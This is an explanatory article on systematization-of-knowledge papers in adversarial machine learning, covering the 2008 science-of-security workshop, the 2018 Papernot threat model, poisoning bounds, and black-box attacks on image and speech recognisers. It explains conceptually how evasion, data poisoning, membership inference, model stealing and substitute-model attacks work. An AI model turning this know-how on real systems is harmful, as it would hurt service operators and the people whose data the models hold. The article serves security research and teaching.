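# Systematization-of-Knowledge Papers on Adversarial Machine Learning

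## What a systematization-of-knowledge paper is and why a security conference created it

A systematization-of-knowledge (SoK) paper is a peer-reviewed paper that evaluates, organises and puts in context published research. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main academic conferences on computer security, first invited such papers for its May 2010 meeting. Security researchers often call the conference "Oakland", after its old home in California. The titles of SoK papers now usually begin with "SoK:".

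A small but growing share of SoK papers deals with adversarial machine learning, the study of how to attack and defend systems that learn from data. The example of a spam filter is enough to explain the field's few basic terms.

### The basic attacks, on a spam filter

Suppose an email provider trains a filter on a million messages that its users have sorted into spam and ordinary mail. Training gives each word a weight, positive if the word appears more in spam and negative if it appears more in ordinary mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a new message and sends it to the spam folder if the total exceeds 3. Real filters are more complicated, but attacks on them work in a similar way.

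A spammer writes a message with the words "lottery" (weight 2.0) and "winner" (1.5), which total 3.5, and the filter catches it. The spammer then adds "meeting" (−0.4) and "invoice" (−0.3) in small print at the bottom. The total drops to 2.8, and the same advertisement reaches the inbox. This is evasion, an attack on a finished model through its inputs. Researchers call the altered message an adversarial example. In image recognition, where most of the research began, the changes to the pixels can be too slight for a person to notice.

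Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The spammer opens a few thousand accounts, sends advertisements to them, and marks each message as "not spam". At the next round of training, the provider's software lowers the weight of "lottery", so the spammer has altered the filter without breaking into the provider's computers.

Membership inference harms people whose emails were used to train the filter. The attacker has a particular email, such as a letter from a clinic to a patient, and wants to find out whether the provider used it for training. Models often give more confident answers on records they were trained on than on similar records they weren't, so an unusually confident score is a clue. The filter still works after the attack, but the attacker has learned that the letter was in one of that provider's mailboxes.

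How alarming this is depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. With white-box access, the attacker can see the model's internals, in this case the list of weights, and can work out which words to add without sending test messages. With black-box access, the attacker can only send messages and see the results. If the provider displays a spam score, the spammer can send a message with and without "invoice" and calculate the word's weight from the difference in scores. If the spammer sees only which folder the message lands in, each test gives only a yes or no, so the attack needs many more messages.

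A provider that says its spam filter "stops 95% of attacks" tells its customers very little unless it also says which attackers it considered. Two research teams can report the same figure, but the results are not comparable if one team tested against a spammer who has the model's weights and the other against a spammer limited to ten test messages a day. Sorting out this kind of confusion across a few hundred papers is a natural job for an SoK paper, although the people who created the format intended it for all of computer security and did not single out machine learning.

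### From a workshop in 2008 to a call for papers

The idea came out of a complaint about security research as a science. On 17 and 18 November 2008, the US National Science Foundation, the intelligence research agency IARPA and the National Security Agency sponsored a meeting of 43 researchers in Berkeley. In their announcement of the *NSF/IARPA/NSA Workshop on the Science of Security* (2008), the organisers wrote that thirty years of effort had solved many specific problems but brought "remarkably little progress" in understanding the underlying principles. For example, they noted that the principles researchers cited most often still came from a 1970s paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, and that hardly any scientific evidence supported them.

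David Evans of the University of Virginia, who led the workshop, summarised the discussion in his report, *NSF/IARPA/NSA Workshop on the Science of Security* (2008). The participants distinguished three meanings of "science". The strong sense means universal laws that yield quantitative predictions, and they could not agree whether security has any. The methodological sense means hypotheses and experiments, which they thought useful in some areas and very hard in others, because an experiment would have to include a model of a creative adversary. The "weak" sense means systematizing and generalizing knowledge. Here they strongly agreed that researchers had produced many good results about particular vulnerabilities but had put little effort into collecting them in a general framework.

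Some of the wishes in that report resemble the aims of later SoK papers on machine learning. Fred Schneider of Cornell suggested a common framework that would sort defences by the policies they enforce and the attacks they stop. One working question was whether computer systems could have formal attack models like those in cryptography, which define exactly what the attacker may see and compute. Evans also reported that researchers seldom reproduced each other's experiments, partly because academics had no incentive to.

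The online bibliography *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge* traces the SoK track to this workshop, and the personal link is easy to see, since Evans went on to co-chair the symposium's 2010 programme committee with Giovanni Vigna. In the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's call for papers for that year, the organisers asked for work that "evaluates, systematizes, and contextualizes existing knowledge", and they named the kinds of paper they would welcome:

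- surveys that give readers a useful view of a large research area;
- papers that bring strong evidence for or against something the field has long believed;
- thorough comparisons, under realistic conditions, of rival solutions to the same problem.

They wrote that such papers needed a separate call because they "would otherwise not be accepted", since they lack novel research contributions.

The organisers explained their reasons more fully in the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions*, posted on the conference's 2011 website. Members had complained, in business meetings and in conversation, that the community "seems to lose memory" of earlier work and produces too many incremental results that do not add up to better general understanding. Some blamed the top conferences for rewarding novelty, which left anyone who spent a year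 organising a field's existing work with nowhere prestigious to publish the result. The organisers offered no measurements to support these complaints, and nobody had counted how often researchers rediscovered old results. The complaints still have some value as evidence because they came from people who had reviewed many papers.

To remedy this, the organisers gave the work the same standing as ordinary research. The same committee reviewed SoK papers, which had the same length limit and appeared in the same proceedings, but it judged them on their value to the community instead of their novelty. It did not compare them with research papers or take slots away from research papers. Asked whether hiring and promotion committees would count an SoK paper, the organisers replied that they could not impose any view but hoped it would count equally. They expected to accept two to four a year and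 said they would rather accept none than accept papers of questionable value.

The committee was a little more generous than that. Ransford, Bandhakavi and Trindade (2010), in *Review of the Security and Privacy Symposium, technical sessions*, recorded that in the first year it accepted 5 of 30 SoK submissions (about 17%) and 26 of 237 research submissions (about 11%). Spring and Illari (2018), in *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis*, counted all the SoK papers the symposium had published by August 2017 and found 35 across eight meetings, more than four a year.

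### How it differs from a survey, a position paper and a benchmark

Spring and Illari's review, which examines how people who respond to computer break-ins make decisions, is a good example of an ordinary literature survey. They searched the publications of selected standards bodies for a fixed list of terms, added three documents from the American intelligence community, excluded whatever failed their written criteria, and classified the rest by type, scope and degree of formality. They found plenty of advice on how to carry out specific tasks but little on how to set priorities when time is short. The value of such a survey depends on its coverage, so another researcher should be able to repeat the search and find roughly the same documents.

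An SoK paper may contain a survey, and the first item in the organisers' list is a kind of survey. But an SoK paper is also supposed to leave the reader with a judgement about the field. In a fuller wording of the call, reproduced in *IEEE Papers*, the organisers encouraged authors to identify the areas that had already received much attention, point out the unsolved ones, and set priorities among them. A survey can be complete without ranking anything, but the distinction isn't sharp. Spring and Illari's survey ends with a list of gaps and research directions, which brings it close to an SoK paper.

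Position papers also offer judgements, but they don't have to survey the literature. The machine-learning conference ICML opened a track for them in 2024, with titles that begin "Position:". One of the first, by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, concerns differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect what a system reveals. Companies and academics had begun to train models on text and images scraped from the web, then adapt them to confidential data under such a limit, and call the result private. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini object that people who put something on the web may not have agreed to let a model memorise it. They defend this view with arguments and selected examples, and were not required to review everything written on the subject.

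A benchmark paper supplies a common test. In *RobustBench* (2021), Croce, Andriushchenko, Sehwag and colleagues ranked image classifiers by how often they still gave the right answer under a fixed set of evasion attacks, with fixed limits on how much the attacker could alter an image. Other researchers can submit new models, so the ranking stays current, unlike a printed SoK paper. The benchmark does not address whether those attacks and limits are the right ones.

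This last distinction was blurred from the start. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Advance Program* (2010) lists five SoK papers in two sessions of their own. Two of the papers consist largely of new measurements and are not literature reviews in the usual sense. Bau and colleagues ran eight commercial scanners for website vulnerabilities against a test site with known holes. Bursztein and colleagues had people solve more than 300,000 CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors, from 21 schemes. Ransford and colleagues noted that no scanner found more than 62% of the holes, and that three or more people agreed on the answer to only 31.2% of the audio puzzles. The other three papers were a guide to two techniques of program analysis, a synthesis of over a hundred publications on how a user can come to trust a computer's software, and a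 paper on machine learning.

### The first example to deal with machine learning

That paper was *Outside the Closed World* (2010), by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley. For years researchers had published systems that learn what normal network traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything unusual. Sommer and Paxson started from the observation that hardly any network operators used such systems, even though the published results were often excellent. Operators relied instead on software that looks for the signatures of known attacks.

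Sommer and Paxson argued that the task itself was the problem. Machine learning works best when it can compare a new case with labelled examples of every category, as a spam filter does after training on a great deal of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector is trained only on normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. The "closed world" of the title is the assumption that whatever does not match the examples must belong to the other category. Ransford and colleagues reported that Sommer made the same point to his audience, saying that machine learning is better at finding commonalities.

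Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in spam filtering. A spam filter's designer can set it to let doubtful messages through, because a stray advertisement in the inbox does little harm. In intrusion detection, a missed attack can be a disaster and a false alarm takes up an analyst's time. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, ten of them hostile. A detector that wrongly flags one innocent connection in a thousand would produce about a thousand false alarms a day, with only ten real attacks to find. These numbers are invented but plausible, and a laboratory paper would have presented a 0.1% error rate as a success.

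The other obstacles arose in moving detectors from the laboratory to real networks. An operator alerted to an unusual connection still has to work out what is wrong, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. Ordinary traffic also varies so much by hour and by site that unusual but harmless activity is common. Researchers also lacked good data. Privacy concerns kept real traffic from being released, so the standard test sets were about ten years old, and a high score on one of them was weak evidence of how a detector would perform on a live network in 2010.

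They recognised that intrusion detection is an arms race, unlike reading handwriting or recommending books, and cited earlier work on disguising attacks to match what a detector classifies as normal, as well as an existing taxonomy of attacks on learning systems. Given what came later, it is surprising that they still played down the danger. They argued that exploiting the details of a particular learning system takes time, effort and expertise, and that most attackers in 2010 were sweeping the internet for any vulnerable machine, so the risk of a sophisticated evasion was small at many sites. They also told researchers to begin every project by stating the threat model, including the attackers' skills and resources and how much evasion mattered. That advice has aged better than their assessment of the risk, which depended on who was attacking networks at the time.

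Sommer and Paxson reported no new experiment. They relied on the literature, the absence of deployed systems and their own experience with network monitoring, so a reader who disagreed could fairly ask whether better methods would close the gap. After the talk, Rob Cunningham, who introduced himself as coming from the machine-learning community, said that some techniques could improve the results. Sommer agreed that he was not dismissing machine learning, only urging care. For systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, he suggested using the classifier to explore data and leaving the final detection to something else. Researchers were still working on the question in 2023, when Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider published another SoK paper on how to assess machine learning for intrusion detection.

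### The spread of the format, and a count

In the call for 2011, the organisers cited "the success of the previous year's conference" and repeated their criteria almost word for word. Other venues later began taking SoK papers, and *Other Conferences with SoK Papers*, a companion page to the online bibliography, lists 29 such venues. AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, began taking SoK papers in 2012. EuroS&P, the symposium's European sister conference, and the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS) followed in 2016. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, took them from its first meeting in 2023, and USENIX Security, one of the largest security conferences, followed in 2024. Nearly all of the 29 are venues for security, privacy or cryptography. The list does not include NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the main machine-learning conferences, so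 SaTML is the closest to a venue shared by security and machine learning.

The bibliography collects papers from the symposium, EuroS&P, PETS, SaTML and USENIX Security. Judging by their titles, twelve of its 125 entries from 2018 onwards concern attacks on machine-learning systems or defences against them, and none of the earlier entries do.

| Year | SoK papers listed | On attacks against machine learning | What those papers cover |
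|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | security and privacy of machine learning in general |
| 2019 | 7 | 0 | |
| 2020 | 7 | 0 | |
| 2021 | 18 | 1 | speech recognition and speaker identification |
| 2022 | 19 | 1 | watermarks that identify stolen image classifiers |
| 2023 | 25 | 3 | proofs of robustness; privacy attacks as games; tools against facial recognition |
| 2024 | 33 | 5 | black-box attacks; copying models from devices; copying them through physical signals; attacks on explanation methods; side effects of defences |
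| 2025 (incomplete) | 13 | 1 | membership inference on language models |

The fall in 2025 is not evidence of a decline, because the list has no entries from USENIX Security or EuroS&P for that year, and none at all for 2026. The earlier rise is real, but part of it reflects new places to publish. Three of the five papers in 2024 appeared at SaTML or USENIX Security, which had only just begun to accept the format. Classifying papers by title is also crude. The count leaves out papers on using machine learning to catch attackers, on attackers who use AI, and on cryptography for training models on private data. A stricter reader might exclude the paper on facial recognition, where the people evading the system are members of the public protecting their privacy. A less strict reader might add a 2025 paper on auditing whether a model was trained on copyrighted data, since that problem resembles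 membership inference.

The only entry for 2018, by Papernot, McDaniel, Sinha and Wellman, came eight years after Sommer and Paxson's paper. It treated machine learning itself as the target of attack and set out a threat model for it.

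## The 2018 survey that set out a threat model for machine learning

Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University wrote the survey with Arunesh Sinha and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan. They posted the first version, "SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning", in November 2016 and published a revised version, "SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning", at EuroS&P in April 2018. The threat model is much the same in both, but the revision omits a theorem about accuracy and robustness that they had presented as one of the main results of the first version.

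Both times, the authors said they were writing because researchers in machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation were all studying attacks on learning systems without a common vocabulary. Theorists had written about learning with "malicious errors" since 1985, while security researchers called much the same problem "poisoning". Some researchers called an attack on a trained model an "exploratory attack", and others called it an "adversarial example".

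Papernot and his co-authors took the idea of a threat model from computer security. They wrote that earlier taxonomies had looked at learning algorithms in isolation, and they wanted to cover the whole system around the model.

### The pipeline as attack surface

Papernot and colleagues diagrammed the stages between a physical input and a machine learning system's response to it. Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign so that a self-driving car mistakes it for a speed-limit sign. A camera turns the sign into an image file, and pre-processing software turns the file into an array of numbers between 0 and 1. The model turns the array into a probability for each kind of sign, and the car brakes or drives on. A network intrusion detector has the same stages, from the traffic on the cable to a decision to shut down part of the network.

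The attack surface is this whole chain, because an attacker can interfere at any point in it. The stickers enter at the beginning, so their pattern has to survive the camera, the image compression and the pre-processing. An attacker who had already broken into the car's computer could instead write false numbers straight into the array or overwrite the model's answer.

Many of the attacks in the survey assume direct access to the model's input array, which makes the attacker's job easier. For attacks without that access, the survey cites Kurakin and colleagues, who photographed printouts of altered images and found that an object-recognition model still misclassified them. Sharif and colleagues fooled a face-recognition system with patterns printed on eyeglass frames.

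The photographs that trained the model came through a chain of their own, which gives the attacker a second way in.

The 2018 text adds a trust model, which the first one lacks. It divides the people around a system into data owners, system providers, consumers and outsiders, and a designer has to decide how far to trust each of them. In the example, the provider is the car maker, the consumer is the driver, and the person with the stickers is an outsider who needs access only to a public road. A contractor who labels photographs for the car maker is easier to overlook and could do far more damage. Papernot and colleagues declined to recommend any particular trust assumptions, which they thought was probably impossible. They make little use of the four roles in the rest of the survey.

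### What the attacker knows and can do

The authors ranked attackers on a trained model from weakest to strongest. The weakest can work only through the pipeline. Next are attackers who know the model's architecture (the type and layout of the network), then those who know its parameters (the weights learned in training), and finally those who know both.

In the stop sign example, the weakest attacker can rent the car, drive it past the stickers and see whether it brakes. An attacker who knows the model's architecture, perhaps from a talk by the car maker's engineers, can train a similar network at home and test stickers on it. An attacker who has extracted everything from the car's software can calculate which patches of the sign matter most. Papernot and colleagues argued that this last case is more realistic than it sounds, because companies compress models and install them on smartphones,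 where a determined person can reverse-engineer them.

They ranked attacks on training in the same way:

- **Read.** The attacker obtains some or all of the training photographs and trains a substitute model on them, to test stickers before going near a road.
- **Inject.** The attacker adds new examples, for instance by uploading pictures of stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" to a public collection that the car maker uses.
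- **Modify.** The attacker changes photographs or labels that the car maker already holds.
- **Corrupt the logic.** The attacker tampers with the training software itself. The authors regarded this attacker as very powerful and difficult to defend against.

The ranking is reasonable as a rough guide, but each level does not always include the ones below it. For example, a stranger who uploads pictures to a public collection can inject data without having read the car maker's files.

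### What the attacker wants

Computer security has long sorted attackers' goals into three kinds: breaking confidentiality, integrity or availability. Papernot and colleagues kept the three and added privacy.

The stickers are an attack on integrity, because they make the model give a wrong answer. The survey separated attacks that produce any wrong answer from attacks that produce a particular one, which it called source-target misclassification. If the car mistakes the stop sign for a "give way" sign, it will probably slow down anyway, so the attacker needs the car to read it as a "speed limit" sign. A milder attack only lowers the model's confidence, which may be enough if the system acts only when confidence is above some threshold.

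Availability is about whether people can use the system. Stickers that make a speed-limit sign look like a stop sign would make a self-driving car stop needlessly. In the 2016 text, the stopped car blocks highway traffic, while in the 2018 text its owner merely loses the use of it. The authors acknowledged that availability is ill-defined for a model on its own. A model that gives wrong answers still produces output, and only the car or the road becomes unusable.

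Confidentiality and privacy both concern secrets, and the trust model helps distinguish them. If the car maker does not trust its customers, it will want to keep the model's weights from them, since the weights may be valuable intellectual property. Customers who do not trust the car maker, or each other, will want to protect their data. For example, someone might work out from the model's answers that the training set included a photograph taken outside a particular house. Stickers reveal no secrets themselves, but an attacker may well steal a copy of the model first to design them.

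### Poisoning and the 9.1% bound

Papernot and colleagues treated poisoning as an instance of an older problem, learning from bad data, and began with a limit from 1993. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li had in mind faults such as a careless teacher or a faulty transmission line, but their model assumed the worst case. Each time the learner asks for an example, an adversary supplies it instead with probability β. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows both the right answers and the internal state of the learning algorithm.

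According to the survey, a learner can achieve an error rate of ε only if β ≤ ε/(1+ε), whatever algorithm it uses. A simple case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one photograph in ten shows an unfamiliar sign, and the learner can tell only from the labels whether the sign means "stop" or "give way". It collects 1,100 photographs, of which the adversary controls 100, or one in eleven. Of the 1,000 honest photographs, 100 show the unfamiliar sign with its correct label. The adversary uses all 100 fakes to show the same sign with the opposite label.

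The learner now has 100 examples on each side, and it would have the same collection if the truth were reversed. It can only guess, and a wrong guess means an error on a tenth of all signs. Collecting more photographs doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same. In general, genuine examples of the disputed sign make up a share ε(1−β) of the data and fakes a share β. The two are equal when β = ε/(1+ε), which is about 9.1% for ε = 0.1.

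Papernot and colleagues wrote that the attacker's share "must be less than 10%", which is true but looser than necessary. The "≤" is also slightly too permissive, because the learner already fails at equality. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* states in its abstract that at a noise rate of ε/(1+ε) or above, no learner can reach the target for any nontrivial problem, however many examples it has.

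A bigger difficulty is their remark that, for large datasets, β can stand for the fraction of the training data that the attacker can modify. In the basic model of Kearns and Li, chance decides which examples the adversary gets, whereas a real intruder in the car maker's database would choose which ones to change. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, call the first situation malicious noise and the second nasty noise. Under mild conditions, and for rules that don't involve randomness, the best achievable error with a noise rate η is η/(1−η) for malicious noise, which is the Kearns and Li bound solved for the error, and 2η for nasty noise, a result from 2002.

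Out of 1,000 untouched photographs, 100 show the unfamiliar sign. An intruder who can pick which photographs to spoil can produce a tie by changing the labels on only 50 of these, which is 5% of the data instead of 9.1%. The survey's bound still holds for such an intruder, but it overstates the learner's resilience by nearly a factor of two.

The bound also describes the worst case. It applies to learners that must handle any distribution of data, and it does not imply that an attacker who controls 9.1% of a real training set can always cause 10% error. The experiments in the survey suggest that ordinary attacks had to change a larger share of the training data. Biggio and colleagues had to flip about 40% of the labels at random to degrade a support vector machine, a standard classifier that they trained to tell two categories apart. They needed roughly ten percentage points less when they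 targeted the examples that the model classified most confidently.

Other attacks targeted systems that keep learning while in use. Kloft and Laskov studied a detector that raises an alarm when an input is too far from the average of recent traffic. By feeding it carefully placed points, they shifted the average, and therefore the boundary of what counted as normal, in the direction they wanted. Perdisci and colleagues intervened before the pre-processing. They added noise to a computer worm's network traffic so that Polygraph, a tool that generates signatures for recognising worms, produced useless ones.

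Papernot and colleagues concluded from this that nobody could say how much damage a given amount of poisoning would do. Theoretical limits on the gap between a model's performance in training and in use were too loose to help, and this became the first of the survey's numbered take-aways. They called privacy during training a traditional access control problem and left it out, so the survey does not cover attackers who join the training process and learn about other people's data from it.

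### The table of attacks and its empty cells

The authors sorted the literature on attacks against trained models into a grid, with rows for what the attacker has and columns for what the attacker wants. The table below gives the number of works in each cell in the 2018 version.

| Knowledge of the model | Access to inputs and outputs | Has training data | Any wrong answer | Chosen wrong answer | Membership | Training data | The model itself |
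|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | full | no | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | – |
| White-box | through the pipeline only | no | 3 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Black-box | inputs and outputs | no | 1 | – | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Black-box | inputs only | yes | 3 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| Black-box | inputs only | no | 2 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Black-box | through the pipeline only | no | 1 | – | – | – | – |

Sixteen of the table's thirty cells are filled, up from thirteen in 2016. Of the thirty entries, which include some works more than once, 22 concern attacks that cause wrong answers and only eight concern attacks on privacy. None of the privacy attacks work through the pipeline.

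An empty cell in the grid may mean that the attack was trivial, that nobody had tried it, or that the authors had left it out. Some of the empty cells probably were open problems. The cell for stealing a white-box model, however, is empty because the attacker already has the model. The grid also has no entry under "chosen wrong answer" for an attacker who sees the model's full output, although it has entries for attackers who see less. That attack must be possible, because the stronger attacker can do anything the weaker ones can. According to the caption, the grid represents the threat models that researchers had explored, but the authors also said that they had picked "seminal and representative works" and could not cite everything.

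There is also no row for an attacker who has both the model and its training data, such as a disgruntled employee. The "inputs only" rows are misleadingly labeled, because one of the attacks in them works by sending inputs to the model and recording the category it assigns to each.

### The take-aways

Four of the 2018 text's eight numbered take-aways concern adversarial examples. The first of these is that models tend to extrapolate in straight lines beyond the region their training data covers, which makes it easy to find inputs that fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues exploited this with the fast gradient sign method, which works out whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel a small fixed amount in that direction. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, a model with close to the best accuracy of its day misclassified 89.4%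 of the altered images.

According to the next two, attacks on physical objects need larger changes, since small ones do not survive the pipeline. The same methods work on systems that learn by trial and error, such as programs that play video games. The last of the four tries to explain transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. It suggests that each model has so many ways of being wrong that two models' errors are likely to overlap, and that two models that do the same task equally well probably draw similar boundaries between categories.

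The most important take-away, on defences, is based on transferability. Many attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how to change the input slightly for the largest effect on the answer. One defence is to train the model so that its answers hardly change near the training examples. The gradient there is almost zero, so the attacker cannot tell which way to change the input. Researchers call this gradient masking.

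An attacker can get round this kind of defence by sending inputs to the protected model, recording its answers, and using them to train a substitute. The substitute has ordinary gradients, so the attacker can make adversarial examples for it and then try them on the original. Papernot and others had used this method against commercial services, causing an image classifier hosted by MetaMind to misclassify more than 84% of their adversarial examples and one hosted by Amazon to misclassify 96%. The authors concluded that attackers can use this method to evade any defence that only makes adversarial examples harder to find, without correcting the wrong answers. The defences they had in mind included defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and three others had developed.

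The take-away on adversarial training, which means adding correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, changed between the 2016 and 2018 versions. The earlier advice was to include examples from all known attacks. By 2018 the authors thought it impossible to cover every input a model might receive, and they wanted models that could recognise inputs far from their training data. They cited a test in which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a model on one kind of adversarial example, attacked it with another, and found that it was no longer robust.

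The final take-away is that guaranteeing differential privacy requires the designer to know how much a single training record can change the model, and then to add enough random noise to hide the difference. For neural networks, only loose estimates of this change were available, so the designer had to add a lot of noise, which often made the model less accurate.

Researchers call that quantity sensitivity. The word also describes how strongly a model reacts to small changes in its input, so the authors added a footnote to distinguish the two meanings. They also used ε for the error rate under poisoning, the size of the change in an adversarial example, and the strength of a privacy guarantee. Each use is standard in its own community, but the authors, who complained about the lack of a common lexicon, could have done more to make the differences clear.

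### The "no free lunch" theorem that disappeared

The last of the 2016 text's ten take-aways came from a section of original mathematics. Papernot and colleagues first observed that a classifier that is right on every possible input cannot be fooled, so adversarial examples are a sign of inaccuracy. They rejected the idea that one must choose between robustness and good predictions. They argued that the problem arises because a learner has to pick its model from a limited family, such as all the classifiers that separate two categories with a straight line.

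Let L be the average error, or loss, of the best model in the family on ordinary inputs. An attacker replaces the ordinary mix of inputs with a different one. The survey calls the attack α-effective if even the best model in the family for the new mix has a loss of L + α. This definition is demanding because the loss must stay above L however much the defender retrains within the family on the attacker's inputs.

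The first theorem assumes that an attacker is present with probability q and uses an attack whose α is at least some positive number α₀. Every model in the family, and every random mixture of such models, then has an expected loss of at least L + qα₀. This is because the loss is at least L + α₀ with probability q and at least L with probability 1 − q, which gives an average of at least q(L + α₀) + (1 − q)L = L + qα₀. For example, if the best model errs on 2% of ordinary inputs, the attack adds ten percentage points, and the attacker is present 30% of the time, every model in the family has an average error of at least 5%.

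The second theorem is more hopeful. Suppose the defender switches to a richer family that contains the old one and reduces the best achievable loss by at least β on any mix of inputs. (This β is unrelated to the β in the poisoning bound.) Against an attack aimed at the old family, the richer one contains a model whose loss is below L + qα₀ − β. In the example, the defender's loss would fall below 4% if β were one percentage point. But the defender loses this advantage if the attacker finds an effective attack on the richer family, because the first theorem then applies again.

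The first theorem is correct, but its definition of an effective attack already contains most of the conclusion. The survey leaves open the more useful question of when such attacks exist. To support the idea that they are common, it includes a drawing in which a straight line fails to follow a curved boundary in a corner with few data points. The theorem also places no limit on how far the attacker may change the inputs, so it has no particular connection to the small changes that made adversarial examples famous.

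The authors claimed more in the introduction, where they said that the theorem describes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness "when learning from limited data". But in the proofs they assumed enough data for the learner to find the best model in the family. For limited data, they made the familiar argument that complicated models overfit small datasets, without proving it. So the theorem does not show that making a model more robust must make it less accurate on ordinary inputs.

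The proof of the second theorem also seems to have a gap. It uses the model from the richer family that does best on the attacker's inputs, and assumes that this model has an improvement of β on ordinary inputs. The definition guarantees that improvement only for the model that does best on ordinary inputs, which may be a different one. Assuming that a single model does well on both would probably save the result, but that is close to assuming that the defender has already solved the problem.

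The 2018 version omits the theorem, its proofs and the take-away. It also omits an introduction to probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the mathematical theory behind them, and a passage that treats attacker and defender as players in a game. The authors had meant to contribute a theory, but in the 2018 abstract they only hoped that somebody would develop one "à la PAC theory".

They did not explain the change. In the published paper they thank Seda Gürses for "shepherding" it, which means that she oversaw revisions before the conference accepted the final text. Reviewers may therefore have asked for the cut. They may also have needed the space, since they mention being short of it in their discussion of fairness. The gap in the proof would have been a good reason too, but these are guesses.

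*A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018), a report on his keynote at the AISec workshop that October, does not mention the theorem either, although formal frameworks were one of his three themes. Papernot recommended differential privacy as a model because it gives a precise definition that holds against any attacker, and he said that security had nothing comparable.

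### What has aged

The threat model has lasted well, better than some of the material inside it. Within six months of publication, Papernot was calling the division into training-time and test-time attacks, with goals grouped under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the "classic" presentation of the field.

The authors concentrated on classifiers, and said so, because most of the research was there. This focus affects the table more than the threat model. "Any wrong answer" and "a chosen wrong answer" are clear goals when the model picks one label from a list. They are much less clear when it writes a page of text, because many answers may be acceptable and the attacker may want one that is accurate but harmful. Papernot made a related criticism of the field in his keynote, saying that researchers had defined attackers by how much they may change an image's pixels, and that such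 definitions make sense only for images.

The survey defines white-box access loosely. Its threat model counts anyone with "some information about the model or its original training data" as a white-box attacker, but it later uses the term in its usual, narrower sense of access to the model's internals. Under the first definition, someone who has a few hundred of the training photographs and knows nothing else is a white-box attacker. The survey's table, however, classifies an attacker with training data and no knowledge of the model as black-box. Two teams could follow the survey faithfully and still use the same word for very different attackers, which is the kind of confusion it was meant to clear up. The survey also places real attackers on a spectrum between the two extremes, and its levels of attacker capability are a better guide than the two labels.

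The survey's coverage of defences has aged most. For attacks on trained models, the authors covered gradient masking in some detail, then adversarial training, and said that the problem was still largely open. They cited a certified defence against poisoning, but described none that could prove a model's answers safe from small changes to the input. They described adversarial training as weak against an attacker who adapts to it. Papernot was more favourable in his keynote, saying that adversarial training, when done carefully, could outperform many defences that were more elaborate, at least against attackers who can change each image only by a limited amount.

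## Attacks without access to the model: speech recognition and image classifiers

Papernot and his co-authors based their 2018 argument about defences on transferability, because attacks through a substitute model had worked well against commercial image classifiers. Two later SoK papers examined how well such attacks work with the access a real attacker has.

*The Faults in our ASRs* (Abdullah, Warren, Papernot and colleagues, 2021) studied attacks on automatic speech recognition (ASR). In its main experiment, no adversarial examples transferred from one model to another. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2024) studied attacks on image classifiers, where adversarial examples do transfer, and found that some claims of progress came from comparing attackers with different resources.

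### From sound to text

Suppose a voice assistant controls the lock on a front door. The owner says "lock", and an attacker wants the assistant to hear "open". Once the microphone has recorded the sound, the recogniser works in four stages:

1. Pre-processing software finds the stretches that contain speech and filters out high frequencies.
2. Feature extraction cuts the recording into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a short list of numbers. The usual recipe measures the energy at each frequency, gives extra weight to the range of human speech, takes logarithms to imitate the way people perceive loudness, and keeps the components that carry most of the information.
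3. A neural network gives every character a probability in every frame. It keeps a memory of earlier frames, because each sound depends on what came before.
4. A decoder turns the probabilities into words. One word covers many frames, so the raw output for "lock" may look like "llo-ockk". The decoder follows several candidate strings at once and settles on a probable one.

Systems that identify a speaker have the same stages except the decoder.

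An image classifier usually takes raw pixels as input. In the speech recognisers that Abdullah and colleagues describe, engineers wrote the feature extraction by hand to imitate the human ear, but the imitation is imperfect. An attacker can exploit this by looking for a sound that people hear as meaningless noise but whose features match a spoken command. Abdullah and colleagues call this a signal-processing attack, and it needs little knowledge of the neural network.

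The other differences make an attack harder, at least for an attacker who uses gradients, as image attackers do. Because the network's output depends on earlier frames, the attacker has to adjust the whole recording at once, and the gradient can shrink to nothing or grow very large as it passes back through time. The decoder's search has no gradient, so the attacker has to replace it with a differentiable substitute. An attacker who wants a particular sentence also has to get a long string of characters right, whereas an attack on an image only has to change one label.

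### Which attackers the speech papers assumed

Abdullah and colleagues sorted attacks by goal, method, knowledge and working conditions. Their four levels of knowledge are finer than the usual two.

| Level | What the attacker knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | the task and all four stages | an open-source recogniser |
| Grey-box | some of these | a Microsoft speaker-recognition service whose feature extraction is public |
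| Black-box | only the task, such as transcribing English | Siri or Alexa |
| No-box | nothing | a caller who knows only that an agency records and transcribes her calls |

The conditions under which an attack works include how the sound reaches the speech recognizer. Submitting an audio file directly is easiest. Playing the sound through a loudspeaker adds echo, background noise and distortion from the equipment, while a telephone line compresses the signal and drops parts of it. An attack that still works under these conditions is stronger than one that needs an unaltered file.

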